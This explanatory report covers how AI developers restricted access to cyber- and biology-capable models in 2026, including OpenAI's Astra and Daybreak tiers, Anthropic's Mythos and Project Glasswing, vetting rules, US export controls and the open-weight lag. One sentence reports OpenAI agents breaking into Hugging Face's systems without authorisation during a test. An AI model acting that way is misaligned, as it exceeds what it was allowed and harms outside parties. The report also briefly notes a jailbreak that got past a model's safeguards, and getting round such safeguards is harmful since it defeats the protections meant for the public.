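For dangerous models, the default has shifted from selling to refusing because developers can't easily identify the most dangerous customers. When critics objected to police use of face recognition, Amazon knew which customers they meant. But the criminals and hostile governments who could do the most harm with a model that can break into computers don't identify themselves when they open an account. A list of banned customers would miss most of them, so developers keep a list of approved customers instead.

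Vetted access also tends to fail differently from a narrowly worded moratorium, which lets through buyers the public thought it excluded. Vetting keeps out people who would have used the model well, such as a hospital's security team still waiting for approval.

### Testing a model and deciding to restrict it

A developer first has to find out what its model can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the company's tests of one model, Astra. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

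Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some of the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a second test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on it than OpenAI's previous model, and found and used two unreported flaws during the test. In tests led by human experts, Astra also built working attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system.

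On 7 August OpenAI said that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities" and would slow Astra's development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model broadly two days later. Anyone could use Astra for ordinary work, but only a small group of testers could use its advanced cybersecurity abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that the testers included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI would not name the organisations.

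Choosing customers carefully addresses only misuse. OpenAI also worries that a model may act without authorisation, as its agents did during a cybersecurity test when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An approved customer could suffer or cause a similar accident.

Anthropic was stricter with Mythos Preview, the first model in its line, and at first withheld the whole model from the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

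### Mythos and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a programme that gives defenders early access to Mythos. Anthropic admitted 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model.

Anthropic said it did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally, but would release models of similar ability once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. Anthropic decides when those safeguards are good enough, much as Axon decides when face recognition is accurate enough to lift its own restriction. But Anthropic's condition came with a programme of work that the company controlled, whereas Microsoft has spent six years waiting for Congress.

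On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they all maintained code that attackers could exploit with catastrophic results. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, were among those admitted.

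A week later, Anthropic released the next version of the model in two forms. Fable 5, for the general public, had classifiers that sent risky requests about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. Mythos 5, for Glasswing partners, was the same model with fewer safeguards. The public got a model of this class nine weeks after the first announcement, but without most of the abilities that had led Anthropic to restrict it.

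On 21 August Anthropic widened access in another way, described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Companies on its Enterprise plan could have Mythos 5 scan their own code and return a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but could not give the model their own instructions. This restriction gives customers much less chance to steer the model towards an attack. Some risk remains because the fixes still reveal where the flaws were.

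On 6 October, six months after the April announcement, Anthropic opened Mythos applications to security teams in general. Direct use of the less restricted model still requires approval, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* applies the same rule to the newest version.

One news headline, listed in Feedbagel's *Anthropic Restricts Claude Mythos AI Access Through Project Glasswing for Security Research*, reports that unauthorised users had reached the model. The listing gives no details of who they were, how they got in or what they did, so it is not enough to show that vetting failed.

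### Checking applicants and monitoring their use

Anthropic's current rules, set out in its *Cyber Verification Program*, have three tiers. The second tier's name includes the term "red team", which means a group that tests a system by attacking it with the owner's permission.

| Tier | Main permitted work | Who may apply | Most users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
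| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, building attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual applicant shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company gives its legal name, address and registration number. Red teams must also show evidence of their work, such as professional certifications or a past test report with the client's details removed.

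These checks establish who the applicant is but not what an employee will do later, so Anthropic also requires background checks, company-controlled devices and strong login security for the upper tiers. Many of these measures are contractual limits, because applicants attest to them themselves. Others are technical controls. For example, if a company on Anthropic's developer platform exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose their special access until it is back within the limit.

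Anthropic normally keeps data on approved customers' use so that it can look for misuse. It keeps this data for 30 days by default with Mythos models. Some customers that already had an exemption may use the programme without this data retention, which leaves Anthropic with less to examine if something goes wrong. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw anyone's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

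Monitoring is difficult because attackers and defenders start with the same request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) pointed out that someone who asks a model to find flaws in "my code" may be planning to fix them or to exploit them in someone else's product.

### OpenAI's trusted access for cybersecurity

OpenAI began with identity checks and admitted more people. It started a pilot in February 2026. On 14 April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Approved users met fewer obstacles when using its existing models. Those who gave further proof that they were cybersecurity defenders could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less. OpenAI first gave this version to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers.

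In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for specialists who test attacks. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists the conditions: identity verification, account security, monitoring, approved uses and legal attestations. From 1 September, individuals also needed a hardware security key, a physical device that makes a stolen password much less useful.

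The tiers differ greatly in what they allow. OpenAI measured how often its models completed requests for advanced work such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. The ordinary GPT-5.6 model completed 1.5 percent of these requests without Blue access and 2.0 percent with it. The specialised model in the Red tier completed 95.0 percent. Blue access removes the separate filters, but the model's training still makes it refuse nearly all of this work. An impostor who got into the Blue tier would therefore gain much less than one in the Red tier.

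In its announcements of the programme, OpenAI mentions no unauthorised access and gives no end date. It can add a restricted stage for each new model, so the limits on any one model may be brief even though the programme is permanent.

### Restricted models for biology

Developers worry that a model that helps design medicines could also help design a dangerous pathogen. OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research, on 16 April 2026. Its first customers included Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026).

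When OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, it admitted only business customers in the United States. The Decoder reported that they had to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against abuse, and limit use to approved people in secure settings. Seven weeks later the company opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*). OpenAI has a separate access route for government and public-health teams.

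Anthropic has a similar Life Sciences Verification Program, through which researchers can apply to use Mythos 5.2. Scientific credentials are probably weaker protection than they seem. CBS News reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The report does not establish that these scientists had vetted access or meant harm, but it suggests that developers need to monitor what qualified people do as well as check their credentials.

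### The government's say over the list

Anthropic chose its first Mythos customers while it was discussing the model with US officials. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

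The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the one attack that Fable 5 demonstrated. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but it named the models it compared, which makes the claim easier to check.

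On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Wingrove and Metz (2026) in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. About 200 firms had been able to use Mythos earlier that month. Engadget reported in *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) that around 100 organisations, all American, regained access first. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), but Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on when the other partners could regain access.

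OpenAI received a request rather than an order. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said publicly that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, according to Fortune (2026), but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to a memo described by The Decoder. The memo is better evidence of how much say the government had, because Altman had less reason to soften his description for employees who had to carry out the arrangement.

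US officials still join Anthropic in reviewing every application for Specialized Access, its top tier. A European electricity company that wants to use that tier to test its grid therefore probably depends on US officials' opinion as well as Anthropic's.

Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set by statute. It objected that the June order gave no specific reasons and was based on a narrow jailbreak of a kind found in every developer's models.

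### Refusing customers by ownership

Anthropic also refuses customers because of who owns them. In September 2025 it barred companies controlled by firms from places where it does not sell, such as China, wherever those companies operate. The bar covers any company in which such firms own more than 50 percent, directly or indirectly. Anthropic argued that these companies might have to share data or cooperate with their governments' intelligence services, and might use its models to develop competing ones.

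This is the older kind of refusal, since any firm in a supported country that is outside the excluded class may still buy ordinary Claude models. Ownership is harder to check than an address, which weakens the restriction. A firm can hold shares through several other companies, and an individual who pays by card may reveal nothing about their employer.

Anthropic has since said that AI laboratories in China used large numbers of false accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. If Anthropic is right, the ban made access more expensive and less convenient but did not prevent it. Training on a stronger model's answers can also help a developer catch up, so false accounts may shorten how long any restriction matters.

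### How long a restriction can matter

A restriction on a dangerous capability loses most of its value once anyone can download an equally capable model. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity, as summarised in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured a lag of four to seven months in the summer, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. It published these figures in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

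Suppose Epoch AI's figure applies to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. An open-weight model of equal ability would then appear between 7 October and 7 November. Defenders had this much time before those dates, depending on when Anthropic admitted them:

| Start of access | Who gained access | Weeks until 7 October | Weeks until 7 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 first partners | 26 | 31 |
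| 2 June | About 150 more organisations | 18 | 23 |
| 21 August | Enterprise customers, through scans of their own code | 7 | 11 |
| 6 October | Security teams that pass the new checks | Less than 1 | 5 |

Defenders therefore get a head start no longer than the lag, and most get less. The exceptions are some first partners, who had slightly more because they had been testing the model for several weeks before the announcement.

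Whether this is enough depends on how long a repair takes. In an invented example, the maker of widely used software needs 2 weeks to confirm a flaw, 6 weeks to write and test a fix and 4 weeks to release it, and most customers need another 12 weeks to install it, for a total of 24 weeks. If one of the first partners found the flaw on 7 April, the repair would be finished two to seven weeks before the open-weight model arrived. If the partner found it eight weeks later, the repair would be finished after the model arrived. The same would be true of a flaw found by an organisation that joined in June.

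Software makers can shorten some of these steps. Customers of Claude Security, a product that then ran on one of Anthropic's public models, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, according to CyberScoop. At that rate, about 700 a week, it would take over 14 weeks to patch the more than 10,000 serious flaws that Glasswing partners had found by early June. The comparison gives only a sense of scale, since these were different flaws in different software, but it fits Anthropic's observation that confirming and repairing flaws had become slower than finding them.

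Publishing a fix can also help attackers by showing them what was wrong. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. In the invented example, the four weeks between writing a fix and releasing the update could be the most dangerous part of the process if the fix is already public.

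### What the lag leaves out

Epoch AI compares models' scores, so its figure does not measure when attacks begin. Criminals may take months to learn to use a new model well, which would give defenders more time. AISI's simulated networks also had no human defenders, so a model that succeeds there may fail against a well-run company.

Other omitted factors make the real head start shorter. A rival may sell a comparable closed model long before an open-weight one appears. AISI named Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April, as among the largest jumps in ability it had seen. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards. A stolen copy or a serious jailbreak could also end the head start at any time.

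Open-weight models may also be more useful to attackers than their scores suggest. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the closed models that performed similarly, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make more attempts with GLM-5.2.

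The lag is also an average of past experience. AISI warned that its result was not a prediction of whether open-weight models would repeat the jump Mythos Preview made. They might take much longer than seven months, or a single release might close the gap. Neither estimate applies to biology, where defenders cannot respond to a new danger with a software update.

A restriction that provides a six-month delay is useful if defenders spend that time repairing the most important software, and the first partners with access to Mythos found thousands of serious flaws in two months. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, therefore went too far in arguing that advances in open-weight models had already made the dispute about who should get Mythos irrelevant. But his argument is a good reason to admit defenders early and not to treat a restriction as lasting protection.

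### How vetted access differs from earlier refusals

| | Earlier refusals | Vetted access in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A customer the vendor has not considered | May buy | May not buy |
| Control after the sale | None over Polaroid film, little over phone crackers kept offline, more over cloud services | Strong while the developer or its cloud partner runs the model |
| Possible substitutes | Products from rival companies | Rivals' models, and open-weight models that anyone can run |
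| What ends or loosens the refusal | A date, a law or a change of policy | Better safeguards, more trusted users or similar models elsewhere |
| The government's position | Mostly the refused customer | Customer, overseer and possible opponent |

A developer that hosts its model can cut off a customer, which Polaroid could not do. The exception is a model running on a network the developer doesn't control, like the Pentagon's copy of Claude. But a customer who is cut off can still look for another product. Cellebrite's phone-cracking tool was hard for Chinese police to replace in 2020 because domestic products were much worse, whereas an AI developer has to expect that a fairly close substitute for its model will be free within a year.

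The government's three roles can conflict. It helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, and was a customer for Mythos, while fighting the company in court over military use. A developer that needs officials' goodwill to release its next model has a reason not to refuse them as customers.

Two weeks after the June order, officials asked OpenAI to wait before releasing its model widely. This request suggests that they were worried about powerful cyber models in general, which counts against seeing the order as more retaliation over the Pentagon dispute. They did treat the two companies differently, but they had a specific report about Anthropic's model, and OpenAI had not yet released its own widely.

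### Whether vetted access favours large companies

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described the main objection to restricting access, which is that the two developers help decide which security companies get the best tools. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. The first partners to receive it included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of the largest sellers of security software. A small competitor without the model could fall behind for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work.

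Anthropic defends its choices by saying it started where an attack would hurt the most people. A flaw in Apple's or Microsoft's software affects far more users than one in a start-up's, so a list based on potential harm will mostly contain large organisations. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups in April and promised $35 million in credits for similar work in August. Many open-source projects depend on volunteers, and their code runs inside large companies' products.

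OpenAI answered the objection more directly, saying it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and would rely on objective criteria and increasingly automated checks. This is a good principle for the lower tiers, where independent researchers can qualify by proving who they are. OpenAI did not fully follow it with its newest models, since it gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies first and kept the names of Astra's testers secret.

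Published criteria can favour established firms too. Anthropic lets a small testing company without the usual accreditations apply for Red Team Access, but only if it has been registered for a year and employs at least two certified testers. The one-year minimum is reasonable, because a criminal could register a company in a day, but it also excludes honest firms less than a year old.

Anthropic competes with some of the companies that apply for access to Mythos. It sells Claude Security, which runs on the model. Other security companies need separate approval to offer customers a service based on Mythos, and they can't yet offer one in which customers write their own prompts. Safety is a good reason for that last rule, since such a service would give unvetted people access to the model. But the rule also protects Anthropic's product, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason matters.

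Price is a smaller obstacle than it was. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) for Mythos Preview once partners had used their free credits, and $8 for Mythos 5.2. Letting an outside body decide who gets access would do more than lower prices to answer the charge of favouritism. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body drawn from companies and governments might be best placed to run large security projects like Glasswing. Under the October rules, Anthropic still decides on applications itself, with US officials involved in the top tier.
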